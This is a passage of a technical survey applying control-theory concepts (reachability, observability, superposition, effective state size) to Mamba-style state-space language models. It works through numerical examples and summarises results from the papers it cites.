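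**The state itself.** Someone who can overwrite the state can reach any value in one step, so the rank test has nothing left to decide. The remaining problem is to choose a small edit that has the intended effect. Amo Alonso and Pavone give a formula for the smallest edit to a transformer's activations that brings a linear reading within a chosen range, and the same algebra applies to a recurrent state. If the reading is wᵀh and the nearest allowed value is r, the edit is

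(r − wᵀh) w / |w|²

If the reading is the sum of the coordinates, the state (2, 1) has a reading of 3. To lower the reading to 2, the formula subtracts 0.5 from each coordinate. If the reading is already in range, the formula leaves the state unchanged.

Nosrati and colleagues write that activation editing still lacks a formal theory of reachability. The edited activations are trivially reachable, so the missing theory concerns which later states and outputs they can produce. An edit can also move the state to a value that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably, a risk that only steering experiments can measure.

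### Reaching a state, holding it and producing an output

Controllability promises that the state can arrive at a target, but not that it can stay there. To hold the state h with a constant input x, the input has to replace exactly what decays:

(I − A) h = B x

In the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, this means h = x (10, 2), so a constant input can hold the state only at multiples of (10, 2). At (1, 1), the slow mode loses 0.1 per step and the fast mode loses 0.5, and no single input can replace both losses. Alternating inputs of −1.4 and 1.45 can still return the system to (1, 1) every two steps, but it passes through (−0.5, −0.9) in between.

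Gating can also hold a state. Tokens with timesteps near zero keep any state almost in place, but they write almost nothing new to that channel.

Producing an output is easier than reaching a state. A system is output-controllable if inputs can bring the output y_t to any value. For constant coefficients, this requires only that the matrix [CB, CAB, CA²B, …] have as many independent rows as there are outputs. The equal-decay system passes this test because CB = 2, so an input of 3 from the zero state produces an output of 6. Yet the system is neither controllable nor observable, although Mabrok and Zafari tie output controllability closely to both properties. Their token influence score, which they also call a measure of controllability, measures how strongly a token affects later outputs, not which states inputs can reach.

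The state can also change while an output stays constant. If the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5 starts at (1, 1) with an output of 2, inputs of 0.3 and then 0.26 keep the output at 2 while the state moves to (1.2, 0.8) and then (1.34, 0.66). A monitor that measured only this output would detect no change.

### Prompts as control inputs

Research on controlling language models through prompts has mostly studied outputs. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) considered gibberish as well as meaningful sentences. The only earlier analysis they knew of, by Soatto and colleagues, considered only meaningful sentences. Bhargava and colleagues define the state as the whole token sequence so far. At each step, the user either adds a token or lets the model generate one. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it, and the model is output-controllable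 if every output is reachable from every starting text.

Nobody can check every output, so the team measured how often a prompt of at most ten tokens could force a chosen next token. They tested three transformers, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, by searching for prompts that worked when placed before Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. They reached the passage's true next token at least 97 percent of the time, and the model's own 75 most likely tokens at least 85 percent of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the most to the least likely, they succeeded 46 percent of the time on Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These success rates are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

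The team also proved a limit on which outputs a controller can reach in a single attention head by choosing k input vectors of bounded length. A target output is unreachable if the fixed text pulls the output too far off the target's direction. The amount the controller can correct grows at most in proportion to k. This bound depends on how attention weights its inputs, so it does not apply to a recurrent layer.

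In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary requests give reliable control. They call a set of outputs controllable only if the model can reach all of it from every starting conversation. In practice, they estimate the set the model can reach from at least 90 percent of starting conversations. They asked three small models for stories with a given degree of formality, scored the results and told the models how far off they were. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Without examples, none of the three did.

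Feedback often failed to bring the output closer to the request. When asked for text that was 96.31 percent formal, Qwen3-4B produced text that scored 99.72. After being told three times that its text was too formal, it still scored 99.64. Larger Qwen models did better, but on a scale from 0 to 1, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

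These results are compatible with the 97 percent in the earlier study because Bhargava and colleagues searched for any prompt that worked, however strange, while Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts from a fixed distribution. The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues requires no knowledge of the model. With 100 possible output ranges, 149 samples are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, every range that at least 5 percent of prompts produce. A range that never appears in the samples may still be reachable through a rare prompt.

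Nosrati and colleagues classify a fixed prompt as open-loop control, meaning nothing corrects the model after the prompt ends, and note that it does not guarantee stability. They describe a shift towards feedback during generation, including methods that restrict which tokens the model may choose and methods that correct its activations whenever they leave a chosen region.

None of the prompting experiments measured whether a prompt can set a recurrent state. Both teams tested transformers and measured only outputs. Cheng and colleagues treated the models as black boxes, while Bhargava and colleagues used the models' gradients, but only to search for prompts. Even the results on outputs might differ for a recurrent model, because its state has to retain the prompt's contribution through the passage that follows. With a constant decay of 0.9, only about 3 percent of a contribution remains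 after 32 tokens, whereas an attention layer can still read the prompt directly.

A successful prompt also gives little information about the state behind the output. Fixing one output y_t = C_t h_t imposes one equation on the N numbers in the state and leaves N − 1 directions free. There are 10^47 possible ten-token prompts and only 50,000 tokens a model might produce next, so for almost any of these tokens, some prompt plausibly produces it. But the same prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of the sign patterns in a single Mamba-2 head.

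## Which classical assumptions input-dependent gating breaks

Kalman's rank tests and the Gramians assume that the effects of separate inputs add up, that the coefficients stay constant, that the choice of input does not change what can be inferred about the state from the outputs, and that the linear equations cover everything between input and output. Input-dependent gating breaks the first three assumptions, and the rest of the network breaks the fourth. These tools therefore apply to Mamba only to the extent that each assumption still holds.

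### Superposition

If a linear system starts from zero, doubling the input doubles the state, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each one alone. Engineers call this superposition.

A Mamba channel with a single mode already breaks it. Gu and Dao proved that with A = −1 and B = 1 the channel reduces to a gate familiar from older recurrent networks:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

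In the simplest case, the gate g_t is the sigmoid of the input, 1 / (1 + exp(−x_t)), which lies between 0 and 1. Starting from zero, an input of 1 gives a state of 0.73. Doubling the input to 2 gives 1.76 rather than double the state, 1.46, because the larger input also increases g_t. In the released code, which multiplies the write by the timestep itself, inputs of 1 and 2 give 1.31 and 4.25.

The effects of inputs at different times don't add either. The sequence 1, 0 leaves the state at 0.37 and the sequence 0, 1 leaves it at 0.73, but 1, 1 leaves it at 0.93 instead of their sum, 1.10, because the second 1 erases more of the first than a 0 would.

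Without superposition, a single experiment no longer characterises the system. *Input Classes for Identification of Bilinear Systems* (Sontag, Wang and Megretski) notes that any nonzero input is enough to identify a linear system, but proves that constant inputs are not enough for typical bilinear systems, in which the input also multiplies the state.

Superposition still holds for the state. Two copies of the channel that receive the same inputs have the same gates, so the difference between their states evolves linearly. For example, an input of 1 multiplies that difference by 0.27, whatever the two states are. An observer who knows the inputs can therefore subtract their contribution from the outputs, as in the constant case. Unlike in that case, the remainder still depends on the inputs, because they set the decays and the read maps.

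### Constant coefficients

When the coefficients vary, products of decays replace the powers of A in the observability matrix:

O_t = [C_t; C_(t+1) A_(t+1); C_(t+2) A_(t+2) A_(t+1); …]

The outputs determine the state h_t if and only if the observability matrix has rank N. The Cayley–Hamilton theorem no longer applies, so the first N rows may not be enough to establish the rank, and a much later token can make the output depend on a direction of the state that affected no earlier output.

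Mamba-2 depends heavily on its read map varying from token to token. Because each head has only one decay, a constant read map would make every row of the observability matrix a multiple of that map, and the matrix would have rank 1. The outputs would then determine only the component along one direction in each of the 64 rows of the head's state, and lengthening those rows would add only unobservable directions.

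A changing read map removes the limit. Suppose both modes of the small system decay by 0.9, and the read map is (1, 1) at one token and (1, −1) at the next. The state (2, 1) then produces outputs of 3 and 0.9, while (3, 0) produces 3 and 2.7. With a constant read map of (1, 1), these two states had identical outputs forever, so gating has made them distinguishable. As with write maps and reachability, the observable directions in a Mamba-2 head are those that the current and later read maps span, as long as no decay is zero. Revealing all 128 directions therefore takes at least 128 tokens. With a constant decay of 0.9, a direction read only at the 128th token has shrunk to about 0.0000015 of its original size by then, so the rank can be full even though that direction is invisible in practice.

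The variation also makes it risky to estimate how strongly each state coordinate shows in the outputs from the current read map alone. Menezes and Kyrillidis do this, arguing that decay makes later outputs matter less. In the example, their estimate gives the direction (1, −1) a strength of zero at the first token, although that direction appears in the next output at 90 percent of its size. Their scores use statistics from many tokens, which reduces the problem, but a coordinate that the model stores for a long time and rarely reads may still score too low.

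Testing each token's coefficients separately doesn't show whether the outputs reveal the state. The equal-decay system fails the constant-coefficient test at both tokens, yet its two outputs together reveal its state. A system can also pass the test at each token without its outputs revealing the state. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and read maps of (1, 1) and then (10/9, 2), a state (a, b) produces an output of a + b at the first token and 10/9 × 0.9a + 2 × 0.5b = a + b at the second, so the two outputs give the sum but not a and b individually.

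Engineers who work with parameter-varying systems know that two systems can match at every constant parameter value but differ once the parameter changes. For example, a one-mode system with a decay of 0.5 behaves identically to a version that multiplies its write by a parameter p and divides its read by p, as long as p is constant. If p changes from 1 to 2 after an input of 1, the first system outputs 1 and then 0.5, while the second outputs 1 and then 0.25. *Comparing global input-output behavior of frozen-equivalent LPV state-space models* (2017) examines pairs like this.

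Gating can also destroy observability in practice. As *Geometric SSM* (2025) notes, Mamba's decay goes to zero as the timestep grows. In the system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, a token with a timestep of 50 multiplies the slow mode by 0.005 and the fast mode by 10^−15. Both factors are nonzero, so the observability matrix still has rank 2. But with noise of 0.1 on the output, the next output determines the slow coordinate's value before the token only to within about 19.

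Gated DeltaNet can erase a direction of the state exactly. In the earlier example, a token with key (0.6, 0.8) and new value 7 turned the state (3, 5) into (3.72, 5.96). The same token also turns (3.6, 5.8) into (3.72, 5.96), so the two starting states can't be told apart from any later output.

### Observability for every input

If a constant linear system is observable under one known input, it is observable under all of them. For nonlinear systems, observability can depend on the input, so there are several distinct observability conditions. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (Andrieu, Brivadis and colleagues, 2024) orders them by strength. Each condition in the table implies the one below it, and "typical" means almost all systems in a precise mathematical sense.

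| Condition | Does a typical nonlinear system satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Every input gives any two states different outputs | No, unless it has more outputs than inputs |
| The zero input gives any two states different outputs | Yes |
| Some single input gives any two states different outputs | Yes |
| For any two states, some input gives different outputs | Yes |

So most systems have inputs that reveal the state, and many also have inputs that hide part of it. Bilinear systems are the best-understood case. Their update in discrete time is

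h_t = (A + x_t M) h_(t-1) + B x_t

where the matrix M describes how the input changes the transition. Suppose A contains decays of 0.9 and 0.5, M adds 0.2 x_t to the second decay, and C = (1, 1). With inputs of zero, the outputs reveal both modes. If the input stays at 2, both decays equal 0.9 and the outputs reveal only the sum. One different input is enough to break the tie. When two states differ by (1, −1), an input of 0 changes the difference to (0.9, −0.5), and the outputs differ by 0.4.

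Brivadis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems*, call inputs such as the constant 2 singular. An input is singular if some nonzero difference between two states, carried forward with the transitions that input produces, never appears in the output. They observe that bilinear systems with one input and one output generically have constant singular inputs.

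A different test shows whether any revealing inputs exist. Sontag and colleagues multiply the read map by every product of A and M, in every order, and check whether the resulting rows span the whole state space. Products with up to N − 1 factors are enough. The example passes because C and CA are already independent. Even when a model passes, a given text may still be singular.

A language model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary. In the first layer of Mamba-2, the current token and the three before it determine all the coefficients, so the layer switches among a finite, though enormous, list of linear systems. Such a system is pathwise observable if the outputs determine the state under every switching sequence of some fixed length. *Learning stability of partially observed switched linear systems* (2023) cites proofs that a finite computation can decide whether a system has this property.

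Mamba-2's first layer fails the condition. If a text repeats one token, the coefficients become constant after four repetitions, and each state row of 128 numbers has only one observable direction. A text that repeats a ten-token phrase cycles through ten read maps, so at most ten directions are observable. In the original Mamba, the modes of a first-layer channel have different decays, so even a repeated token can make the channel's whole state observable, in exact arithmetic, if the read map gives every mode a nonzero weight.

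In Mamba-3, the angle of rotation also affects which coordinates can be read. In the parity example, the read map takes only the first coordinate, and half-turns never move the second into its place. But the angle depends on the input, as *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes. A token that causes a quarter-turn changes the state (2, 1) to (−1, 2), so the read map now receives the original second coordinate with its sign flipped.

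### Is Mamba a bilinear system?

Mamba's update is linear in the state and its transition depends on the input, as in a bilinear system. However, a bilinear transition has the form A + x_t M, while Mamba's decay is the exponential of a nonlinear function of the input. *B'MOJO* (2024) derives a bilinear form by replacing exp(Δ_t A) with the first-order approximation 1 + Δ_t A, then treating certain functions of the input as extra inputs.

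For A = −1 and a timestep of 0.1, the approximation gives 0.9 and the true decay is 0.905. At a timestep of 3, it gives −2 and the true decay is 0.05. At a token with that timestep, the approximate model doubles the old state and flips its sign, while the real layer almost erases it. The approximation may work for texts on which all timesteps stay small, but not for studying how a layer forgets.

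*Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (2024) describes Mamba in continuous time as a linear controlled differential equation, a broader class of system in which the state changes linearly and signals computed from the input drive the change. This class allows any nonlinear gate, but the observability results assume that an experimenter can choose the driving signals freely. In Mamba, one token determines all the signals together, so there may be no token that produces the combination needed to reveal a hidden direction.

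Mamba's recurrence multiplies the old state by a decay computed from the input. Fujii and Yamakita (2026) include this product in their own equations in *Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba*, so their claim that the recurrence contains no multiplicative interaction between state and input is too strong. Mamba does lack a product that carries information from one mode to another. Their experiments on NARMA-10, a prediction task that requires multiplying the current input by the input from nine steps earlier, suggest that this matters. Over 11 training runs, standard Mamba had a mean squared error of 0.0042. A version in which all channels share one state reached 0.0035, and one that also adjusted each mode's own decay reached 0.0034. Adding a full matrix of products between state and input lowered the error to 0.0013.

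Treating a Mamba layer as a parameter-varying system requires no approximation. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, calls the layer quasi-parameter-varying because the parameter that sets its coefficients comes from its own input rather than from an outside signal. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) likewise notes that tokens usually both set the gates and drive the recurrence.

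Engineers often ignore this link and treat the parameter as free. The enlarged model then includes every trajectory of the real system. *Automated Linear Parameter-Varying Modeling of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls a model with this property a global embedding. The enlarged model also includes trajectories the real system can't produce. In the one-mode gate, an input of 1 always gives a gate of 0.73, but the enlarged model also allows a gate of 0.1 for that input. Two states that produce different outputs under every gate sequence therefore do so for every text, but if they differ only under some sequences, it's possible that no text produces any of those sequences.

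*Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) shows that a stability guarantee for the enlarged model may not hold for the real system at equilibria other than zero if the parameter depends on the system's own signals. A Mamba layer avoids this problem while its inputs are given, because its gates don't depend on its own state, but they do once the model generates text.

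### What surrounds the recurrence

The classical tools also assume that the linear system can be isolated from the rest of the network. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) do this for layers with constant coefficients. They extract the recurrence from the surrounding convolutions, nonlinear functions and skip connections, shrink it, and put it back. Because the coefficients are constant, the extracted system is the same for every text. In a selective layer, the parts around the recurrence help determine its coefficients, so the system varies with the text.

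The original Mamba computes the timestep after its short convolution (*MambaQuant*, 2025). If the convolution spans four positions, replacing one token changes the gates at that token and the next three. To change only what the layer writes at one token, an experimenter has to intervene after the convolution and hold the gates fixed.

**Normalisation.** In the original Mamba, the layer's output before its final projection is an exact sum of one contribution per mode, plus a term that bypasses the state. Bhattacharya rebuilt this output from the contributions with a relative error of at most 2.3 × 10^−7. In Mamba-2, a normalisation step after the recurrence divides the outputs by their overall size. Outputs of 3 and 4, for example, become 0.85 and 1.13. If the first output drops to 0, the second becomes 1.41, even though its value before normalisation is still 4. The sum is therefore exact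 only before normalisation.

Editing one layer's state changes that layer's output, which becomes part of the input to every layer above. Those layers then compute different gates, so the edit's effect is linear in the lowest edited layer but nonlinear in the rest of the network.

When a model generates text, each output token becomes the next input. The state then influences its own future gates, so two copies of a layer with different states may stop receiving the same inputs. Brivadis and colleagues warn that such feedback can itself produce singular inputs. A language model stuck repeating one token is an example, because that text makes nearly all of the first layer's state in Mamba-2 unobservable. Brivadis and colleagues also prove that, for bilinear systems satisfying two rank conditions, almost any sufficiently small change to the feedback rule restores observability. Random sampling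 could have a similar effect by breaking a loop, but their theorem covers smooth feedback in continuous time, not tokens.

### Frozen gates

The usual fix is to record the gate values on one text and hold them constant, so that the time-varying observability matrix and Gramians apply. Whether this frozen system correctly predicts the effect of an intervention depends on what the intervention changes.

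| Change to the recorded run | Do frozen gates predict the recurrence's new output? |
|---|---|
| This layer's state, with the same inputs | Yes, exactly |
| The written signal x_t, with the gates held at their recorded values | Yes, exactly |
| A token of the text | No, because the gates change |
| The state of a lower layer | No, because this layer's inputs change |
| The state, followed by newly generated text | Only until the first token that differs |

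In the one-mode gate, freezing the gates gives the correct effect of changing the state but not of changing an input. After inputs of 1 and 1, the state is 0.93, which frozen gates divide into 0.20 from the first input and 0.73 from the second. Adding 0.5 to the state after the first input raises the final state by 0.13, as frozen gates predict. If the second input changes from 1 to 0, frozen gates predict a final state of 0.20, but the actual state is 0.37 because the smaller input also erases less of the first one.

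Freezing the gates can also give inaccurate predictions for very small changes to an input. In the same example, the frozen-gate prediction is that the final state rises by 0.73 per unit of the second input. The true slope is 0.78, because a larger input also opens the gate. If the state before the second input had been −3, the true slope would have been 1.52, about twice the frozen prediction. Calculating how the layer responds to a slightly different embedding therefore requires the full derivative, including the embedding's effect on the gates.

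Freezing the gates at their recorded values restores superposition for that run, but the coefficients still vary over time, so results that need constant coefficients, such as the error bound for balanced truncation, do not apply. Replacing the recorded gates with their average would make the coefficients constant, but could remove observability. For example, the read maps (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0). With equal decays, the averaged system's output never depends on the second coordinate, although both coordinates can be recovered from the outputs of the recorded run.

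A frozen analysis also covers only the text it came from. In all eight trained models that Bhattacharya tested, the modes that carried most of a layer's output varied more between types of text, such as prose and code, than within one type. Repeating the analysis on many texts can show how widely a finding holds, but doesn't guarantee that the finding will hold for the next one.

The repair also requires that a layer's gates not depend on its own state. All the Mamba versions meet this condition for given inputs, but one variant that Fujii and Yamakita propose mixes the previous state into the input before computing the gates. Editing the state therefore changes the gates, and the prediction made with frozen gates fails even for the edited layer. On NARMA-10, this variant's error was 0.0012, compared with 0.0013 for the version whose transition depends only on the input, so giving up linearity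 brought little benefit on that task.

### Attempts to build observability in

A designer could instead try to build a layer that is always observable. Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024), in *Sparse Mamba*, made an early attempt. Besides the controllable variant described earlier, they proposed one in the observable canonical form. This form fixes the read map to pick out the last coordinate and gives A a standard pattern. With two state numbers, the pattern is

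A = [0, −a; 1, −b], C = (0, 1)

When the coefficients are constant, the observability matrix has full rank for any a and b. If A is itself the transition, the current output is the second coordinate, and the next output is the first coordinate minus b times the second, so the two outputs together determine both coordinates.

Even if a and b differed for every token, the outputs would still reveal the state for every text, as long as the transition kept this pattern. The construction resembles a known result for nonlinear systems. According to *On the triangular canonical form for uniformly observable controlled systems* (2017), systems that are observable for every input can, under an additional condition, be written in a triangular form that supports a standard observer.

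But Mamba applies an exponential to A, and exp(Δ_t A) does not keep the pattern. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the state is a slowly fading oscillation. At a timestep of 3.16, half its period, the transition multiplies both coordinates by −0.73. If every token has that timestep, the outputs depend only on the second coordinate, so the first cannot be recovered from them. The guarantee for constant coefficients therefore does not hold when timesteps depend on the input.

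Hamdan and colleagues trained models with about 64 million parameters on four datasets and compared their perplexity, but their experiments did not test observability. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Mamba | Observable form | Controllable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 10.46 | 10.05 | 9.89 |
| OpenWebText | 99.25 | 99.37 | 98.54 |
| ArXiv | 70.33 | 72.27 | 69.62 |
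| Cosmopedia | 30.50 | 30.12 | 30.02 |

The observable variant did worse than Mamba on two of the four datasets. The controllable variant did better on all four, but the 5 percent improvement in the paper's abstract comes from CodeParrot, and the other gains range from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Both variants have about 0.2 percent fewer parameters than Mamba. With one result per model and dataset, differences this small could come from chance, and nothing in the experiments connects the differences to observability or controllability.

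Gracyk's training penalties take a different approach. The theorem for Mamba uses the two conditions from the earlier eigenvector test, which are that all decays are distinct and every mode has a nonzero read weight. For a diagonal system with one output, the determinant of the observability matrix is the product of the read weights and all the differences between decays. In the two-mode system this is 1 × 1 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.4. The determinant is zero only if a weight is zero or two decays are equal. Checking these conditions takes less computation than computing high powers of A and is less prone to numerical error. Mamba-2 cannot meet the condition of distinct decays, because all the decays in a head are equal by design.

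The tests used two small systems, one with 3 state variables and 2 outputs and the other with 15 state variables and 10 outputs. The penalties reached zero, and the determinant rose during training and then levelled off. Gracyk confirmed full rank directly in the smaller system but found this hard to do in the larger one. Gracyk reports no results for language models. Gracyk also assumes that the model learns its starting state, whereas a Mamba language model normally starts from zero, and acknowledges that such constraints limit what a model can learn.

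Gracyk's theorem treats the coefficients as constant, but it still holds when the read map is constant and only the timestep varies, as it could in a channel of the original Mamba. With the inputs' contribution removed, the outputs are samples of a fixed weighted sum of N decaying exponentials, and the timesteps set the intervals between samples. If the N decay rates are different, this sum can cross zero at most N − 1 times. The outputs therefore cannot be zero at N successive tokens unless the state is zero, so no sequence of timesteps can hide a direction completely. The argument requires real decay rates, so it does not apply to the oscillating example.

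A read map that depends on the input removes this protection. The read maps (1, 1) and (1.11, 2) meet Gracyk's conditions at both tokens, yet both outputs equal a + b. Learned read maps are unlikely to cancel a direction this exactly on a real text, but they may come close, and the penalties do not limit how close. The observability Gramian of a recorded run measures how weak a direction has become, but only for that text.

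## How much of the past a state retains

Each token's write to the state fades as later tokens multiply it by their decays. The half-life of a write is 6.6 tokens at a constant decay of 0.9 and one token at a constant decay of 0.5. With gating, the half-life is no longer a fixed number of tokens. Multiplying two of Mamba's decays adds their timesteps, because exp(Δ_1 A) exp(Δ_2 A) = exp((Δ_1 + Δ_2) A). A write to the slow mode of the two-mode system therefore halves each time the later timesteps add up to another 6.6. This takes 66 tokens if each has a timestep of 0.1, or one token with a timestep of 6.6.

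### Why selective models forget exponentially

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measure a token's influence as the derivative of a later output with respect to that token's input. They prove that this influence shrinks at least exponentially with distance if the transition is diagonal, all decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, inputs are bounded, and the coefficients depend smoothly on the inputs. The guaranteed rate depends on the largest decay factor that any mode ever has, which can be very close to 1, so the theorem alone does not show that Mamba forgets quickly.

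In measurements on Mamba models of several sizes, an earlier input's influence fell roughly exponentially with distance, both before and during training. Mamba-Codestral-7B found a sentence hidden in a long document more reliably when it was near the end than near the beginning, while position made little difference for the transformer Mistral-7B. In another test, models classified images read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 percent, but noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8 percent.

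When the transition mixes modes, its entries no longer show directly how fast the state shrinks. Zubić and Scaramuzza, in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, instead use an energy function V, which assigns a nonnegative number to each state. Their theorem, in continuous time, has two conditions:

- For every sequence of gates and inputs, V grows by no more than the energy the input supplies (the product of input and output, added up over time) minus β|h|² per unit of time, for some β > 0. Engineers call this strict dissipativity.
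- V always lies between k_1|h|² and k_2|h|², for two positive constants.

If the driving input is then switched off, V falls at a rate of at least β|h|², which is at least (β/k_2)V. It follows that, for any sequence of gates,

|h(t)| ≤ √(k_2/k_1) e^(−βt/(2k_2)) |h(0)|

A Mamba layer would not easily meet the first condition. The same β has to work for all gates, so the timestep must have a positive lower limit. The inequality also has to hold for inputs of any size, which forces the write and read maps to match. With V = |h|²/2, for example, every C_t would have to be the transpose of B_t, but Mamba computes the two maps with separate weights. A diagonal layer whose decays stay below some number less than 1 forgets exponentially even without this match.

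Zubić and Scaramuzza tested a related inequality on a forecasting model that contains Mamba layers. Penalizing violations during training reduced them by about 92 percent across seven datasets and four forecast horizons, and raised the forecasting error by less than 0.018 percent. The penalty did not make forecasts from corrupted inputs more accurate.

Zubić and Scaramuzza also describe conditions under which forgetting is irreversible. Suppose a single energy function of the form hᵀQh/2 satisfies the inequality for every gate sequence. The match between the maps then becomes C = BᵀQ, so a direction h with Qh = 0 has Ch = 0 for every read map the gates can produce. The rank of Q can fall over time but never rise, so no later token can make that direction affect the output again. They do not claim that trained Mamba models have such an energy function.

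### Effective state size

A decay rate describes how long a trace lasts, but not how many separate traces the state keeps. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, count them with a method from control theory. With the gates frozen on one text, a layer's outputs are a matrix times its inputs, and each entry is the weight of one input in one output. For the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix for four tokens is:

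| Output | Weight of x_1 | Weight of x_2 | Weight of x_3 | Weight of x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y_3 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |
| y_4 | 0.854 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |

Anything the first two inputs contribute to the last two outputs has to pass through the state after token 2. The lower left block, with rows (1.06, 1.4) and (0.854, 1.06), contains those contributions. The effective state size at that point is the rank of this block. Here are three cases:

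| System | Rows of the block | Effective state size |
|---|---|---|
| Decays 0.9 and 0.5 | (1.06, 1.4) and (0.854, 1.06) | 2 |
| Both decays 0.9, constant maps | (1.62, 1.8) and (1.458, 1.62) | 1 |
| Decay of zero at token 3 (a full reset) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 |

For a fixed linear map from inputs to outputs, this rank is the smallest state size that any linear recurrence with the same outputs can have at that point. The block is the product of two factors, one that maps past inputs to the state and one that maps the state to future outputs. If the state has n numbers, the block therefore has rank at most n. Conversely, any block of rank r can be factored through r numbers, which can serve as the state. In the equal-decay system, the recurrence s_t = 0.9 s_(t-1) + 2x_t produces the same outputs as the original with one number instead of two.

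Mamba's decays never reach exactly zero, so the exact rank would hardly register even a strong reset. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore use the block's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each of its independent directions. The tolerance version counts the singular values above a chosen threshold. The entropy version divides them by their sum to get shares p_m and computes

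exp(−Σ p_m ln p_m)

The effective state size equals r when r singular values are equal, and is smaller when a few dominate. The block for decays of 0.9 and 0.5 has singular values of 2.22 and 0.032. Its effective state size is 2 at a tolerance of 0.01, 1 at a tolerance of 0.1, and 1.08 by the entropy measure.

If token 3 has a timestep of 50, the larger singular value drops to about 0.009 and the smaller one almost vanishes. The tolerance version then gives 1 at a threshold of 0.001 and 0 at 0.01. The entropy version gives about 1 because it does not depend on the overall size of the singular values. It can therefore fail to detect a nearly empty state, so the team uses the tolerance version to look for such states.

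### Why it is only a lower bound for gated models

In a gated model, the block depends on the text, including text after the cut. Parnichkun and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest recurrence may then require future inputs, so the rank gives only a lower bound on the state size the layer needs.

For example, suppose both modes decay by 0.9, the first token writes x_1 to the first coordinate, and the second writes x_2 to the second. The state is then (0.9x_1, x_2). If all later tokens read with (1, 1), the effective state size is 1, because the sum 0.9x_1 + x_2 is enough. If one of them reads with (1, −1) instead, the effective size is 2. The later read maps aren't yet determined at the second token, so the layer has to keep both numbers.

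The paper also proposes a version of effective state size that uses only the past. This is the rank of the factor that maps past inputs to the state, which is 2 in this example. The paper is wrong to equate effective state size with the smaller of the two factors' ranks, because effective state size can be lower. If past tokens write only along (1, −1) and later tokens read only along (1, 1), both factors have rank 1, but the block is zero and so has rank 0.

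### Effective state size in trained models

To find out whether the measure predicts performance, Parnichkun and colleagues trained small networks on associative recall, in which a model sees a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for each key it is asked about. They compared four types of layer:

- linear attention, whose state never decays
- weighted linear attention, with constant decays
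- gated linear attention, with input-dependent decays like Mamba's
- ordinary softmax attention.

Each network had two such layers. The tasks had 8 to 128 key-value pairs in sequences of 64 to 2,048 tokens, and each channel of the recurrent layers had a state of 8 to 128 numbers. Effective state size per pair correlated with accuracy much more closely than full state size per pair did. The correlation mostly disappeared when effective state size was not divided by the number of pairs. During training, accuracy and effective state size rose together mainly when the task was hard and the state was small.

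The networks failed in two ways. With only 8 state numbers per channel, they used nearly the whole state and still lost accuracy as the number of pairs grew. With larger states and 128 pairs, gated and weighted layers used little of their state, while linear attention used more and did better. The team calls this second failure state collapse and attributes it to the long products of decays. A training penalty that pulled the decays towards 1 let the gated and weighted layers outperform linear attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The penalty also makes every trace last longer, so this result does not show that the rank itself caused the improvement.

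Linear attention does not always recall well. In a recall test in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), linear attention without gates had low accuracy even with only 16 or 24 pairs, whatever its state size. Gated layers became more accurate as their state grew, and they needed a larger state to recall more pairs.

Mamba's initialisation can also waste state. Parnichkun and colleagues removed Mamba's short convolution and found that the remaining layer could not learn the recall task at any state size from 16 to 256. Even before training, enlarging the state did not reliably raise its effective size. The cause is the initial values of A, which are −1, −2, −3 and so on. At a timestep of 0.1, the 16th mode keeps 20 percent of its value at each step, but the 256th keeps only about 10^−11. When they spaced these values more closely in a similar layer, its effective state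 size and accuracy both rose.

Effective state size can also help predict how well a layer can be compressed. In one experiment, smaller layers with 16, 32, 64 or 128 state numbers per channel were trained to imitate the input-output matrix and outputs of each layer in trained gated networks with 256. At every size, the imitation was worse when the original layer had a larger effective state size.

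When Falcon Mamba 7B processed a few unrelated sentences separated by end-of-sequence tokens, its effective state size dropped at each separator. The drops were much smaller when periods replaced those tokens. This replacement had little effect on attention-based models of similar size, perhaps because they can keep earlier text in memory and do not need a signal to clear it.

The team then trained four language models with a billion parameters each, one for each layer type. Softmax attention showed the clearest drops, followed by gated and then weighted linear attention, while plain linear attention showed none. The models ranked in the same order when predicting word pairs that had already appeared in the text. But softmax attention also has a state that grows with the text, and four models are too few to separate the effect of these drops from other differences.

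In hybrid networks that combined gated and softmax layers, accuracy correlated with the largest effective state size among the softmax layers. The effective state size of the gated layers made no clear difference, so a recurrent layer's effective state size may be a poor predictor of how well a hybrid model recalls facts.

### How much state a task needs

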